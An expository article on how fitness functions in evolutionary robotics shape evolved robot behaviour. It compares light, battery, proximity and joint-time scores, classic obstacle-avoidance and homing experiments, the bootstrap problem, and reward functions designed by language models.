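# Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics: bodily and interactive criteria, and how experiments bias the values that evolve

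## How robots are evolved and scored

Researchers in evolutionary robotics breed robots instead of programming them. The experimenter starts with a population of random control programs, lets each one drive a robot, scores the result, and copies the best scorers with small random changes. After several hundred rounds, the population usually contains programs that can do the task. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, trace the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in the 1950s that intelligent machines might be too difficult for a human to design and that mutation and selective reproduction could produce them instead. The first experiments with autonomous robots followed in the early 1990s. Engineers use the method to get controllers they could not easily write by hand, while biologists and cognitive scientists use it to watch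 behaviour evolve under conditions they control.

The experimenter chooses a fitness function, the rule that gives each robot its score, and the rest of the procedure depends on that score. The function may measure a state of the robot's own body, such as its battery charge, or the robot's relation to something else, such as its distance from a lamp or its success with a partner. The choice matters for understanding what such a robot comes to value, in the modest sense of what makes some situations count as better than others for its behaviour.

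### The evolutionary cycle

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) defines the controller as the computational part of the robot, which takes in sensor readings and puts out motor commands. A genome, usually a list of numbers, specifies the controller. Often the numbers are the connection strengths in a small neural network.

In each generation, the experimenter loads every controller into a real or simulated robot and lets it act for a fixed period, called a trial. The fitness function turns what happened in the trial into a score. An algorithm then copies the genomes of the controllers with the best scores, sometimes mixing the genomes of two parents (crossover) and changing some values at random (mutation). The offspring enter the population and the trials start again.

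An experiment from October 2026 shows the scale involved. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved simulated e-pucks, two-wheeled robots about seven centimetres across, to find a dark patch of floor that stood for food. Two robots with the same genome searched a one-metre arena for 60 seconds per trial. The population held 48 genomes of 1,768 numbers each, and every genome got six trials per generation. A genome's score was the fraction of time each robot spent on the food, averaged over the two robots and the six trials. The ten best genomes passed to the next generation unchanged. The other 38 came from crossover between parents drawn at random from the best 25, plus random noise. The 150 generations took 43,200 one-minute trials, or thirty days of robot time, which a desktop computer simulated in about six hours. The resulting controllers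 kept each robot on the food for a little under 60% of a trial. Evolving controllers on physical robots takes longer, and some of the first work on a real robot took up to ten days of continuous running.

Six trials give only a noisy estimate of how good a controller is, so choosing the highest of 48 estimates favors lucky controllers as well as good ones. Montes-Gonzalez therefore retested the best controllers of the last ten generations in 12 fresh trials to choose a champion, then reported its score over another 100.

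Methods of choosing parents vary. *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (2026) evolves robots' bodies and gives each new body a period of learning to tune its control. Its algorithm chooses parents by tournament, drawing 20 robots at random from a population of 200 and making the best of the 20 a parent. The top robot in the population is included in about one draw in ten, so it can expect to parent some 20 of the next 200. *Integrating Sample Inheritance into Bayesian Optimization for Evolutionary Robotics* (2026) draws only five at a time, which cuts the top robot's chance to about one in forty per draw and gives weaker designs a better chance of becoming parents. Its score is simply how far the robot gets from its starting point in 30 seconds, but one run still takes 500 generations and around 300,000 evaluations.

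Under tournament selection, or a rule that keeps the top third, only the order of the scores matters. A controller that wins by a thousandth gains as much as one that wins by half the scale. Two fitness functions that rank behaviours identically therefore have the same effect on selection under these methods.

Factors other than the score also influence what evolves. In preliminary runs for *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots*, robots without a size limit grew continuously. The experimenters suspected that adding a module disturbs a working body less than other mutations do, so enlarged offspring kept their parents' good scores more often. They therefore capped the robots' size.

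### The network inside the robot

Nelson and colleagues' survey put neural networks at about 40% of the field's work and evolvable programs at about 30%. Among the networks, a common choice in studies of adaptive behaviour is the continuous-time recurrent neural network. *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Associative Memory Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) gives the standard equation, which for a single neuron i reads:

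τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The terms do the following:

- yᵢ is the neuron's state, a running number that corresponds loosely to the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane.
- τᵢ is the time constant. It multiplies the rate of change, so a neuron with a large τ responds slowly.
- −yᵢ is a leak. With nothing coming in, the state decays towards zero and loses about 63% of its value in each period of length τ.
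- θⱼ is the bias of a sending neuron j, which shifts its state up or down before the S-shaped function σ squeezes the result into an output between 0 and 1.
- wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. A positive weight pushes the receiving neuron up and a negative one pushes it down.
- Iᵢ is input from outside the network, typically a sensor reading. Some versions, such as the one in *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks*, give this input a weight of its own.

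"Recurrent" means that the connections can form loops, including from a neuron back to itself. Such a self-connection can make a neuron work as a memory. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so a neuron with a self-weight above 4 and a suitable bias has two stable resting values. A brief input can switch it from one value to the other, and it stays there after the input ends.

Evolution sets the weights, biases and time constants. In *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, Rohde and Di Paolo let weights range from −8 to 8, biases from −3 to 3 and time constants from 16 to 516 simulation steps. The genome also determined which neurons and connections existed. Robots in a group can share only some parameters. In *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026), the members of a simulated flock share their time constants, biases and input scaling, which group-level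 selection tunes, but each has its own matrix of connections between neurons.

In the simplest experiments, the weights stay fixed throughout the trial, but the robot's behaviour can still change because the states y depend on what has happened so far. The e-puck experiment used a different network, built from gated recurrent units. At each step, a gated unit keeps a share of its old state and replaces the rest with a new candidate value. A continuous-time neuron does much the same when simulated in small time steps, but its time constant fixes the share, whereas the gated unit recomputes it from its inputs at each step.

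### Bodily and interactive criteria

A bodily criterion scores a state of the robot's own body, such as how strongly light activates its sensors or how full its battery is. An interactive criterion scores a relation between the robot and something outside it, such as its distance from a target or the time it spends there with a partner.

The distinction between bodily and interactive criteria is a working one, and the labels are not standard terms in the field. The closest published distinction is in *Evolutionary Robotics* (Silva, Correia and Christensen, 2016), which describes an axis from internal to external fitness functions. Internal functions use only data from the robot's own sensors, while external ones need an observer with precise measurements. Bodily criteria are often internal and interactive ones external, since a robot usually carries a battery gauge but not a tape measure.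 However, a robot with a range sensor can measure its distance to a wall, which is a relation to its surroundings, and a robot without a thermometer cannot measure the temperature of its motor, which is a state of its body.

Light sensing is near the border between bodily and interactive criteria. A light sensor's activation is a state of the body, but the lamp causes it, and experimenters often use it as a stand-in for being near the lamp. *Exploring the effects of robotic design on learning and neural control* (2023) defines phototaxis, movement towards a light source, as minimising the distance between robot and light, but scores each robot by its light sensor's value at the last step of the trial. This stand-in is harmless only if the reading depends on distance alone, rising steadily as the robot gets nearer, with nothing blocking or turning the sensor. Both measures then rank robots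 alike.

The substitution also occurs in less obvious places. In Montes-Gonzalez's arena, time on the food is calculated from sensor readings, though it looks like an interactive measure of where the robot is. The program counts the robot as on the food when the average of its three floor sensors drops below 500. Ordinary floor gives about 856 and the dark patch about 171. The relation and the body state coincide because the experimenter designed the floor so that they would.

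### Four formulas

Let a trial last from time 0 to time T. Each of the formulas below gives a number between 0 and 1.

**Mean light-sensor activation** = (1/T) ∫ ½[s_L(t) + s_R(t)] dt

The left and right sensors give readings s_L and s_R between 0 (dark) and 1 (fully lit), and the formula averages them across both sensors and over time. *On an Immuno-inspired Distributed, Embodied Action-Evolution cum Selection Algorithm* (2018) uses a similar formula, which takes the brighter of two readings at every step, adds a term for moving fast and straight while avoiding obstacles, and sums the total over the trial.

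**Mean battery charge** = (1/T) ∫ e(t)/e₀ dt

In *The Ecology of Action Selection*, Seth scored simulated foragers by their battery charge. The battery holds 200 units when full (e₀) and loses one at every step. Food can refill it, and the agent dies if it runs out. A life lasts at most 800 steps. At each step the agent scores e(t)/e₀, its current charge divided by 200. An agent that starts full and never eats dies after 200 steps with about 100 points out of a possible 800, so the score rewards both staying alive and eating often.

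**Mean proximity** = (1/T) ∫ max(0, 1 − d(t)/d(0)) dt

The distance to the target at time t is d(t). A robot scores nothing while it is at its starting distance, scores at half the full rate when it is halfway to the target, and scores at the full rate when it is at the target. The "max" stops the score from going negative, so moving away scores no worse than standing still. Rohde and Di Paolo scored phototaxis this way, but because they moved the lamp several times within a trial, they measured progress from the robot's distance at the lamp's latest move. They also multiplied the result by a factor that shrinks when one wheel persistently turns faster than the other, which penalises constant turning.

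**Joint time at the target** = (1/T) ∫ a₁(t) · a₂(t) dt

Here a₁(t) is 1 while the first partner is at the target and 0 otherwise, and a₂(t) is the same for the second partner, so the product is 1 only while both are there. Small changes to this formula alter what each robot has to do. Montes-Gonzalez recorded the time both robots spent on the food together but left it out of the score, which averages the two robots' separate times. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, a receiver and a sender that can detect food share a ring-shaped world with five foraging sites. The score counts only the time the receiver spends at the right site during the last 20 of 100 steps, so the sender can be anywhere at the end if it has communicated the site to the receiver.

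Most experiments run several trials per controller, so the experimenter must also decide how to combine the scores. *Exploring the effects of robotic design on learning and neural control* places a lamp in each of four directions and tries adding the four scores, multiplying them, and taking the lowest. If one robot scores 1 for three lamps and 0 for the fourth, and another scores 0.6 for all four, the first ranks higher under addition (3 to 2.4), but the second ranks higher under multiplication (0.13 to 0) and under the minimum (0.6 to 0). Rohde and Di Paolo compromised by ranking the trials from worst to best and giving each half the weight of the one before it, so that with six trials the worst carries slightly more than half the total weight.

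### Two robots and a lamp

A small calculation shows how differently these formulas can score the same behaviour. In this example, two robots, A and B, start a 100-second trial facing a lamp from the same distance. Each has a left and a right light sensor. A sensor reads 1 if the lamp is within its field of view, at any distance, and 0 if not. Robot A stands still. Robot B drives to the lamp at constant speed, arrives after 20 seconds, and then circles it closely with one sensor lit until the trial ends.

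Robot B is based on work by Rohde and Di Paolo, whose robots carried sensors of this kind, pointing 60 degrees to the left and right. Each sensor covered half the horizon, so only a lamp within about 30 degrees of straight ahead lit both. They were mainly studying "value systems", meaning separate neural modules that judge how well an agent is doing, and used light-seeking as a test case. The robot they analysed in detail turned right until its left sensor detected the lamp, approached in nearly straight segments with small corrections, and then circled the lamp anticlockwise with only the left sensor lit. Its network connected sensors directly to outputs, with no hidden neurons or loops.

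| Score | Robot A | Robot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean light-sensor activation | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Mean proximity | 0 | 0.9 |
| Mean battery charge, only movement drains it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean battery charge, everything drains it, lamp recharges | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Joint time at the lamp, partner is A | 0 | 0 |
| Joint time at the lamp, partner is a B | 0 | 0.8 |

Robot A, which does nothing, gets the higher light score. Both its sensors are lit for the whole trial, which gives 1.0. B has both lit for 20 seconds and one lit for 80, which gives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Under this score, robots that stay still and face the lamp would replace those that seek it. The result depends on details that an experimenter might settle without much thought. If the program took the brighter of the two readings at each moment, as the 2018 light-and-obstacle score does, A and B would tie at 1.0. If the readings rose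 as the robot got closer to the lamp, B could well score higher.

Scoring by proximity reverses the order. A stays at its starting distance and scores 0. B's closeness rises evenly from 0 to 1 during the 20-second approach, averaging 0.5, then stays at 1 for 80 seconds if its circle is tight enough to count as zero distance. Averaged over the 100 seconds, B scores 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9.

The battery rows apply the same formula in two different worlds. In the first, only movement drains the battery, at one unit a second from a full charge of 100, and there is no charger. A keeps its full battery and scores 1.0, while B runs down steadily from 100 to 0 and scores 0.5. In the second, the battery drains at that rate even when a robot stands still, and the lamp keeps any robot that reaches it fully charged. A runs down from 100 to 0 and scores 0.5. B falls to 80 on the way to the lamp, averaging 90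 for 20 seconds, then stays at 100 for the remaining 80 seconds and scores 0.98. Although the formula and each robot's behaviour are the same in both worlds, selection for a full battery produces robots that stand still in the first and robots that seek the lamp in the second.

A robot's joint score depends on its partner. B behaves the same way in both pairings, but it scores 0 with an A, which never arrives, and 0.8 with another B, because both are at the lamp from the twentieth second on. If partners meet at random and a share p of the population behaves like B, a B can expect to score 0.8p. When B-like behaviour is new and rare, this is close to 0, so selection barely favours B over A. Pairing each robot with its own clone, as Montes-Gonzalez did, solves this because a new B then always meets a B. Averaging the partners' separate times would also help, because a mixed pair would score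 0.4 instead of 0, though A would get credit for B's trip.

### Whose score it is

Neither robot in the example could have worked out its proximity score from its sensor readings at any one moment, because an on-off sensor doesn't measure distance. The distance comes from the simulator or the experimenter's tape measure, and the experimenter decided that it should count. Interactive scores make this observer's standpoint easy to see. In one of the first experiments, from 1992, the observer was a person who had to watch a six-legged robot and mark each performance, according to Silva and colleagues.

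Bodily scores also reflect the experimenter's standpoint, though this is easier to forget. The robot may carry a battery gauge and even have a sensor for it, but the experimenter decides that a full battery is worth 1 and an empty one 0. In an ordinary evolutionary run, the program computes the score from the trial and uses it to decide which genomes to copy. The controller never receives the score or any other signal that the trial went well or badly. Some researchers run the evolutionary algorithm on the robots themselves while the robots work, so the robots compute their own scores, but the scoring rule still comes from outside.

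The formula alone does not determine what a score selects. The two battery worlds show this in theory, and Floreano and Keller report something similar in real machines. Their round robots evolved to move through a looping maze without collisions. The robots had six distance sensors on one side and two on the other, could drive equally well either way, and had a fitness function that did not specify a direction. In every replicate, the best robots evolved to drive with the six-sensor side in front, because those that led with the two-sensor side hit corners more often. They also settled at about half their top speed and stayed there through another 100 generations. The sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, so a faster robot would have hit the wall before its sensors detected it.

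A homing experiment with the same robots is even closer to the lamp example. The score combined wheel speed with distance from the walls and did not include battery charge. But the simulated battery lasted only 50 control cycles of a 150-cycle trial, and the only place to recharge was a black patch in a corner, under a small light. After 200 generations, the best robots roamed the arena, returned to the patch with about 10% of their charge left, and stayed just long enough to turn round. Time in the corner added very little to their score because the walls were so near, but recharging there let them keep moving and scoring elsewhere. If the battery had never run down, the same score would presumably have produced robots that kept well away from that corner.

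Sensors can make as much difference as the arena. Each of Montes-Gonzalez's e-pucks could send a one-bit signal, and its partner could detect the direction it came from. Signalling did not count towards the score. In three runs where the robots could detect the food only by driving over it, the champions scored almost the same, between 0.57 and 0.60, but signalled differently. In one run they signalled in 96% of the steps they spent on the food and hardly ever elsewhere. In another they signalled almost constantly while off the food, and in the third they never signalled and searched alone. Montes-Gonzalez then gave the robots a compass, two extra inputs with the direction and nearness of the food, without changing the fitness function. In the only run with the compass, the robots drove almost straight to the food and spent 93% of the trial on it, and by generation 90 the whole population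 had stopped signalling.

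## The view that fitness should measure the task

An engineer who wants a robot to clear pegs out of an arena can say exactly what counts as success, but usually can't say which wheel should turn when. Nelson and colleagues start their survey from this problem. Every movement changes what the sensors pick up, which changes the next movement, and for most interesting tasks no one can write manageable equations for that loop. The engineer therefore concludes that fitness should state the task and assume as little as possible about the solution.

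A pursuit experiment shows what engineers hope to gain by scoring only the task. Floreano, Mondada and colleagues describe two populations of robots evolving against each other in *Evolution of Embodied Intelligence*. The predators had a camera. The prey could detect objects only about 2 cm away but drove twice as fast. Earlier simulations at the University of Sussex had scored predators by their closeness to the prey, but this experiment scored only the time until the two robots touched. After 20 generations the predators chased the prey. After 45 they watched from a distance and cut it off. After 70 they parked by a wall and waited, because the prey now sped along the walls too fast to detect them in time. A closeness score would have lowered a predator's fitness while it waited, so it might well have selected against the ambush.

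This view also affects what counts as progress. Nelson and colleagues would see a real advance in evolving a light-seeking robot with a fitness function that contains less knowledge of the solution than earlier ones did, because evolution would have found more of the solution itself. They would not see one in halving the computing time needed to evolve the same robot.

### Seven classes of fitness function

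The survey sorts fitness functions by how much the designer has to know about the solution beforehand. It separates behavioural terms, which measure how the robot acts, from aggregate terms, which measure what it has achieved. From most prior knowledge to least, the classes are:

- Training-data functions compare the controller's outputs with a set of correct ones. A robot might learn to copy the steering of a person who drove it by remote control.
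- Behavioural functions contain only behavioural terms. In 1998, Jakobi scored an eight-legged robot on four rules: walk forward when nothing is near, turn one way for an obstacle on the left, turn the other way for one on the right, and back off when the bumper touches something. Nelson and colleagues comment that this amounts to programming the robot in a roundabout way.
- Functional incremental functions change during the run, from an easy skill to a harder one. Lee's group evolved one controller to push a box in a straight line and another to drive around it, then a third to switch between the two so that the box ended up at a light.
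- Tailored functions contain aggregate terms but may add behavioural ones or give credit for partial success. A shepherd robot scored 100% for herding another robot into a goal area, a fixed lower percentage for getting it close, and nothing otherwise. The best controller succeeded in 67% of tests on real robots.
- Environmental incremental functions keep the score the same while the experimenter makes the world harder. Miglino's group gave a goal-seeking robot 200 generations with a single wall in the way, then 200 with a dead end that it had to back out of.
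- Competitive functions make a robot's score depend on its opponents. In one experiment, two teams searched a maze for each other's home marker, and a controller's score came from its wins, draws and losses.
- Aggregate functions measure only the result. A Sony AIBO, a four-legged robot dog, evolved to push a ball under a score equal to the distance between the ball's first and last positions.

The class of a fitness function depends on how the designer describes the task. In one experiment, the function for a small indoor blimp scored only its speed. Nelson and colleagues call this function aggregate when the task is simply to move. They treat wall avoidance as implicit in that task, because a blimp stuck against a wall has no speed. If the task had been to inspect every corner of the room, the same function would have reflected the designer's guess about how to do it.

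Some evidence suggests that robots can evolve without the designer's knowledge of how to do the task. In 1997, Nolfi evolved a robot to carry pegs out of an arena, using a very elaborate score that allowed only one overall strategy. Nakamura later evolved almost the same behaviour, in simulation only, with a score that counted just the time left when the robot finished. Another group compared four scores for pushing a box towards a light, including some built from sensor readings and wheel speeds. The simplest score, the distance the box moved minus half the final gap between box and robot, reportedly gave the best controllers.

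This evidence is weaker than it looks. The difference in the box-pushing comparison was not statistically significant, and Nelson and colleagues point out that researchers probably did not publish most of their failures. Their survey can therefore show that task-only scores are sometimes enough for simple tasks, but not how often they fail. They also acknowledge that their ranking leaves out the knowledge designers put into sensors, arenas and starting positions.

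### Three dimensions of fitness

Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, use three scales instead of one and call the result fitness space.

The functional–behavioural scale describes whether a score measures the causes of behaviour or its effects. For a walking robot, a functional score might measure how closely the leg controller's rhythm matches the one the designer thinks is right, while a behavioural score might measure the distance walked. This usage is nearly the opposite of Nelson and colleagues', which classes distance walked as an aggregate term. A functional score keeps the result close to what the designer had in mind, but it may not reflect a worn wheel that makes a wheeled robot veer to one side. A behavioural score lets evolution compensate for the wheel, but it may also lead a robot meant to walk to crawl instead.

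The external–internal scale concerns whether the robot itself could measure the quantities in the score. The explicit–implicit scale concerns how many constraints the designer imposes, which Floreano and Urzelai suggest estimating roughly by counting the components in the formula.

They compare two imaginary scores for a legged robot:

f₁ = 2a + b·d

f₂ = c + d

Here a rewards the leg rhythm the designer wants, b is the distance covered, c is the current sent to the motors, and d is high when a sensor under the belly is clear of the floor. The first score, f₁, is more functional because it includes a, more external because something outside the robot has to measure b, and more explicit because it has more parts. Floreano and Urzelai expect f₁ to produce efficient walking but to need more generations and a larger population. The second score, f₂, uses only what the robot can measure, and may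 well produce robots that dance on the spot. Floreano and Urzelai would regard f₁ as automated engineering and f₂ as an attempt to let behaviour emerge.

Mean light-sensor activation, mean battery charge, mean proximity and joint time at the target all fall near the behavioural and implicit ends of these scales, because each measures an effect of what the robot does and none has many components. They differ mainly on the external–internal scale. The light and battery scores are internal, while proximity is usually external. Joint time is in between, because a robot may be able to detect that it has reached the target but needs a signal from its partner to detect that both have.

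Fitness space therefore puts the light score and the battery score in almost the same place, although they can rest on quite different assumptions about the task. Nelson and colleagues' classes capture this difference better. If the task is to reach the lamp, a reward for pointing at it would count as a behavioural term, which is a guess about how to get there. The guess can fail because a robot can earn the reward by standing still and facing the lamp. The proximity score relies on a milder guess, that being closer is always better, but in a building full of corridors a robot can get steadily closer to the lamp while driving into a dead end.

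### The obstacle-avoidance score, term by term

The field's classic fitness function comes from Floreano and Mondada's work with the Khepera, the round robot that evolved to drive around a looping maze. At each control step the program computed

f = V · (1 − √Δv) · (1 − s)

and averaged the result over the trial. V is the average speed of the two wheels, ignoring direction. Δv is the difference between the wheel speeds, this time counting backwards as negative. s is the reading of whichever proximity sensor is most active, and it rises as the robot nears an obstacle. All three run from 0 to 1. After 50 generations, or about two days on the real robot, the best controller drove complete laps without touching a wall.

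Nelson and colleagues class this as a behavioural function, because nothing in it measures whether the robot got anywhere. Each term blocks a cheap way of scoring on the other two:

- Without V, the best robot is one that stands still in the open. Its wheel speeds are equal and its sensors detect nothing, so it scores a perfect 1.
- Without the Δv term, a robot can spin on the spot at full speed, well away from the walls, and also score 1.
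- Without the s term, the robot has no direct reason to keep its distance from the walls. What happens next depends on how the program measures speed. If it reads the commands sent to the motors, a robot pressed against a wall at full power gets full marks. If it reads how fast the wheels turn, and the wall stalls them, the robot still has to avoid collisions to score.

Multiplying the three terms also matters, because if the program averaged them, the robot standing still in the open would get two-thirds of the maximum score. The square root increases the penalty for slight curves. A speed difference of 0.04 lowers the score by 20%, compared with 4% without the root. Lund and Miglino used a similar formula but squared the difference, which reduces the penalty to 0.16%.

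Researchers have since dropped each of these terms, and the robots didn't always behave as the formula alone would suggest. *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* describes the homing experiment with the charger in the corner, which Floreano and Mondada set up by lifting constraints from the maze run. Nelson and colleagues give its score as V(1 − s), so spinning in the open should have been ideal. But the battery ran out a third of the way through a trial, so a spinning robot could collect at most a third of the available score, and the need to recharge partly made up for the missing term.

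Marocco and Floreano left out the sensor term when they evolved a larger robot with a camera. The robot learned to get around its simple arena in only 15 generations. Ziegler and Banzhaf scored only the difference between the wheel speeds, and a smaller difference was better. A motionless robot would get a perfect score, yet they reported controllers that moved around and avoided obstacles. Something else in the set-up, perhaps the form of the controller, must have kept the robots moving.

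A task-based alternative is to measure the distance travelled. Hoffmann and Montealegre measured it with a trailing wheel on a LEGO robot. After 20 generations, their best controller drove slightly faster than a hand-written one and didn't hit any obstacles. Distance alone replaced all three terms, but the circuit was small, and the robot could hardly drive far without avoiding the walls.

### When every robot scores zero

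Despite the appeal of task-only scores, designers keep adding terms, mainly because a random controller usually can't do any part of a difficult task. If every robot in the first generation scores zero, selection can't favor one over another. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the problem becomes serious. Suppose one random controller in 10,000 scores above zero. A first generation of 100 then has a 99% chance of containing none that do. If each new controller is effectively random too, the search will take about 100 generations to find one, or four days at the pace of the maze experiment. If the chance is one in a billion, it will take about ten million generations, or more than a thousand years.

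A score that rewards only the completed task can get evolution started, but whether it does depends on the controller as well as the task. Floreano and Urzelai put a robot in a small arena with a lamp at one end and a black patch at the other. The lamp came on only after the robot had crossed the patch, and the score was the share of 500 steps that the robot spent under the lit lamp. A robot that completed only half of the sequence scored zero. Networks whose connections changed during the trial reached scores of about 0.6, and networks with a separate fixed strength for each connection reached about 0.5. With a third design, in which all the connections into a neuron had the same fixed strength, even the best robots stayed at zero in all ten runs.

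When the score stays at zero, one solution is to evolve the behaviour in stages. At Sussex, Harvey's group wanted a camera hanging from a movable frame to approach a white triangle and avoid a white rectangle. They first rewarded it for moving towards a wall with a large target, then for approaching a smaller target, and finally for approaching the triangle while keeping away from the rectangle. Each stage took 20 generations and started from the best controller of the previous stage. The final controllers used just two patches of the camera image, and told the shapes apart by whether the patches lit up together or one after the other as the camera swept sideways. Nobody had planned that method, but the stages did favour controllers that approached white things first and only later learned which ones to avoid. Comparing the shapes before moving would not have raised the score in the first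 two stages.

Nakamura changed the robot's starting conditions in stages and left the score alone. For the first 100 generations, the simulated robot began each trial already holding a peg and only had to take it out of the arena. For the next 400, the peg was right in front of its gripper. In the last 100, the robot started from a random position. The score contained no hint about how to do the task, but the starting conditions broke it into carrying, gripping and searching, introduced in that order. The experimenter had to know a workable solution in order to design these stages.

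Sub-task rewards give partial credit within a single score. Kamio and Iba evolved robots to push an object to a goal. They gave credit for moving the object at all and for catching sight of the goal, and took points off when a robot turned away from the goal after seeing it. The partial credit helps evolution select among early robots that can't yet complete the task, but the penalty assumes that a good robot keeps the goal in view. A robot that had to walk around to the far side of the object before pushing could lose points for the detour.

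The maze teams had a fallback score that interfered less. If no controller in the population could win a single game, the program scored each one by how far its robots travelled, with penalties for getting stuck and for impossible motor commands. Once any controller won, the program scored the whole population by wins, draws and losses. After 450 generations, the best controllers could compete with hand-designed ones. The assumption that good players explore directly affected only the generations in which no controller could win, although later controllers descended from the ones selected then. Novelty search, which rewards robots for behaving differently from earlier ones, avoids the problem by leaving the task out of the score.

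Floreano and Urzelai warn that extra components can also make the bootstrap problem worse. This fits with the examples above, because the effect depends on how the components combine. A robot can score for one part of the task if the terms are added, but if they are multiplied, it scores nothing until it manages every part at once.

### Fitness functions written by language models

The same trade-off has returned in reinforcement learning, where a training algorithm uses a reward after each action to adjust the controller during its lifetime. *RDA* (2026), which uses a language model to design rewards for simulated robots, includes two baselines for comparison. The lower bound is a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and the strong baseline is a set of hand-built rewards with terms for things like distance and balance. Several recent systems are designed to produce rewards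 like the hand-built ones automatically.

Systems that use language models to design rewards usually evolve them. The model writes a batch of reward functions as code, and each one trains a robot. A fitness function scores the trained robots, and the model rewrites the best rewards for the next round. The system searches for the reward r that maximises F(L(r)), where L is the training process and F is the fitness function. This automates the design of r but does not supply F. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) criticise Eureka, an influential system from 2023, on these grounds, because it could improve rewards automatically but people still had to define good performance.

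In *EvoNav*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a simulated robot crossing a space with up to 20 moving people. Because full training takes a lot of computation, the program evaluated the first ten generations of rewards without training any robots. It checked whether each reward ranked a set of recorded journeys in the same order as a simple rule, which put success first, then progress, then collisions. Later stages trained small networks and finally full ones. With the same network and training procedure, the robot reached its goal in 93.2% of trials using the evolved reward and 89.4% using an earlier hand-made one, and collisions fell from 7.9% to 4.5%.

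The designers' assumptions are still easy to find. The language model started from a simplified version of a human-made reward, with a bonus for arriving, a penalty for collisions and a term for distance to the goal. The ranking rule was based on measures the researchers had chosen, and it did not reward keeping out of people's way. The share of time the robot spent in people's predicted paths rose from about 4% to nearly 8%.

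The evolved rewards also contained more assumptions about the solution than the initial reward. They added penalties that grew as the robot neared a person, and others for straying from the shortest path. In Nelson and colleagues' scheme, these are terms about how to do the task. The engineers no longer had to write such terms themselves, but the language model put more of them into the reward.

Cardenoso and Caarls tried to automate F as well. Their system takes a written description of the robot and a one-line goal, such as making a simulated four-legged "ant" run forward as fast as possible. Language models write the rewards and the measures for judging them, and three machine-written judges vote on the best candidate. The system ran ten times on each of five tasks, and its average result was worse than the hand-written reward on all five. The best of the ten runs did better than the hand-written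 reward on four tasks, once by only a small margin, but the researchers identified that run using their own measures of success.

The ants still did better when the researchers supplied the measure. When the system chose its own measures, the ants trained on its final rewards averaged a forward speed of 5.3 in fresh tests. With the researchers' measure instead, the average rose to 7.0, about the same as for the hand-written reward, and the results varied much less between runs.

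The written descriptions contain assumptions too. Cardenoso and Caarls assembled them from existing documentation and the simulator's source code. The description for a small quadcopter, which must hover near a fixed point, lists the distance to that point among the available readings, so the system did not have to work out that distance might matter or find a way to measure it.

Language models can also introduce assumptions that no engineer chose. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports that model-written rewards can include terms that correlate with success without contributing to it, and that current methods mostly find these terms by trial and error. Trials can reveal such a term only if it lowers the trained robot's score on the measure used to evaluate it.

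## The view that fitness should measure the body's upkeep

Some researchers score an agent's upkeep, usually by how much energy it has, and let whatever behaviour keeps it supplied evolve. They want to know how behaviour like finding food and keeping warm arises in animals, which nobody assigns those jobs, so they would rather not specify it in advance. Scoring a task makes more sense when the experimenter has one in mind. By scoring upkeep, these researchers hope to base the standard of success on the agent's own needs instead of the experimenter's wishes.

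### Ashby's essential variables

The idea goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) wanted a definition of adaptive behaviour that did not depend on anyone's opinion. He rejected defining it as responding correctly to a stimulus, because "correctly" could only mean "conforming to what the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do".

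Ashby's own definition starts from the body. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one makes no difference to his survival, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die. Ashby called quantities like blood pressure essential variables. They depend closely on one another, so a rat whose pulse has stopped will soon stop breathing and cool to room temperature. An experimenter can find them by changing the animal's starting state in many ways and watching whether it recovers or drifts further and further from its normal condition. An animal survives as long as no essential variable leaves its limits, and a form of behaviour is adaptive if it keeps these variables within their limits.

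Blood glucose is one of Ashby's examples. A level below about 0.06% starves the tissues, and one above about 0.18% causes other harm. When the level falls, adrenaline makes the liver release stored sugar, and the animal also gets hungry and eats. When the level rises, insulin makes the liver take sugar back, and the kidneys excrete some of the excess. By Ashby's definition, eating and the liver's response are both adaptive because they help keep glucose within these limits. Di Paolo (2006) was still teaching students almost the same definition half a century later.

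Ashby's definition classifies behaviour as adaptive or not adaptive, but it doesn't supply a fitness function. Glucose has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so a score that rewarded maximum glucose would favour diabetic animals. A score based strictly on Ashby's definition would measure how long an animal kept all its essential variables within their limits, and all animals that never crossed a limit would tie. Robot experiments have mostly instead rewarded a fuller store of energy, or given points for some other activity for as long as the energy lasts.

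### A robot that returns to its charger

In Floreano and Mondada's homing experiment, the robot earned points for an activity other than recharging while its energy lasted. The robot, a Khepera 55 mm across, moved in a 40 by 45 cm arena with a charging patch of about 8 cm radius in the corner. The lamps above the patch were the only light in the room.

The battery was simulated and recharged instantly when the robot crossed the patch. A charge lasted 50 steps of 380 milliseconds, or about 20 seconds. A trial ended when the battery ran out or after 150 steps. The robot's real battery ran for 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge, so using it would have extended the experiment from ten days to about six years.

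At each step the robot earned V · (1 − s), which rewarded speed and distance from the walls. This was the maze score without its term for driving straight. The program divided the total by 150, however long the robot had lasted. The formula had no term for the battery, the charger or the light, and the robot earned no points while it was on the patch.

Recharging affected the score only by giving the robot more time. A robot that happened to cross the patch once could get up to 50 extra steps, which might nearly double its score. Selection could therefore start from chance crossings and gradually favour robots that steered towards the patch.

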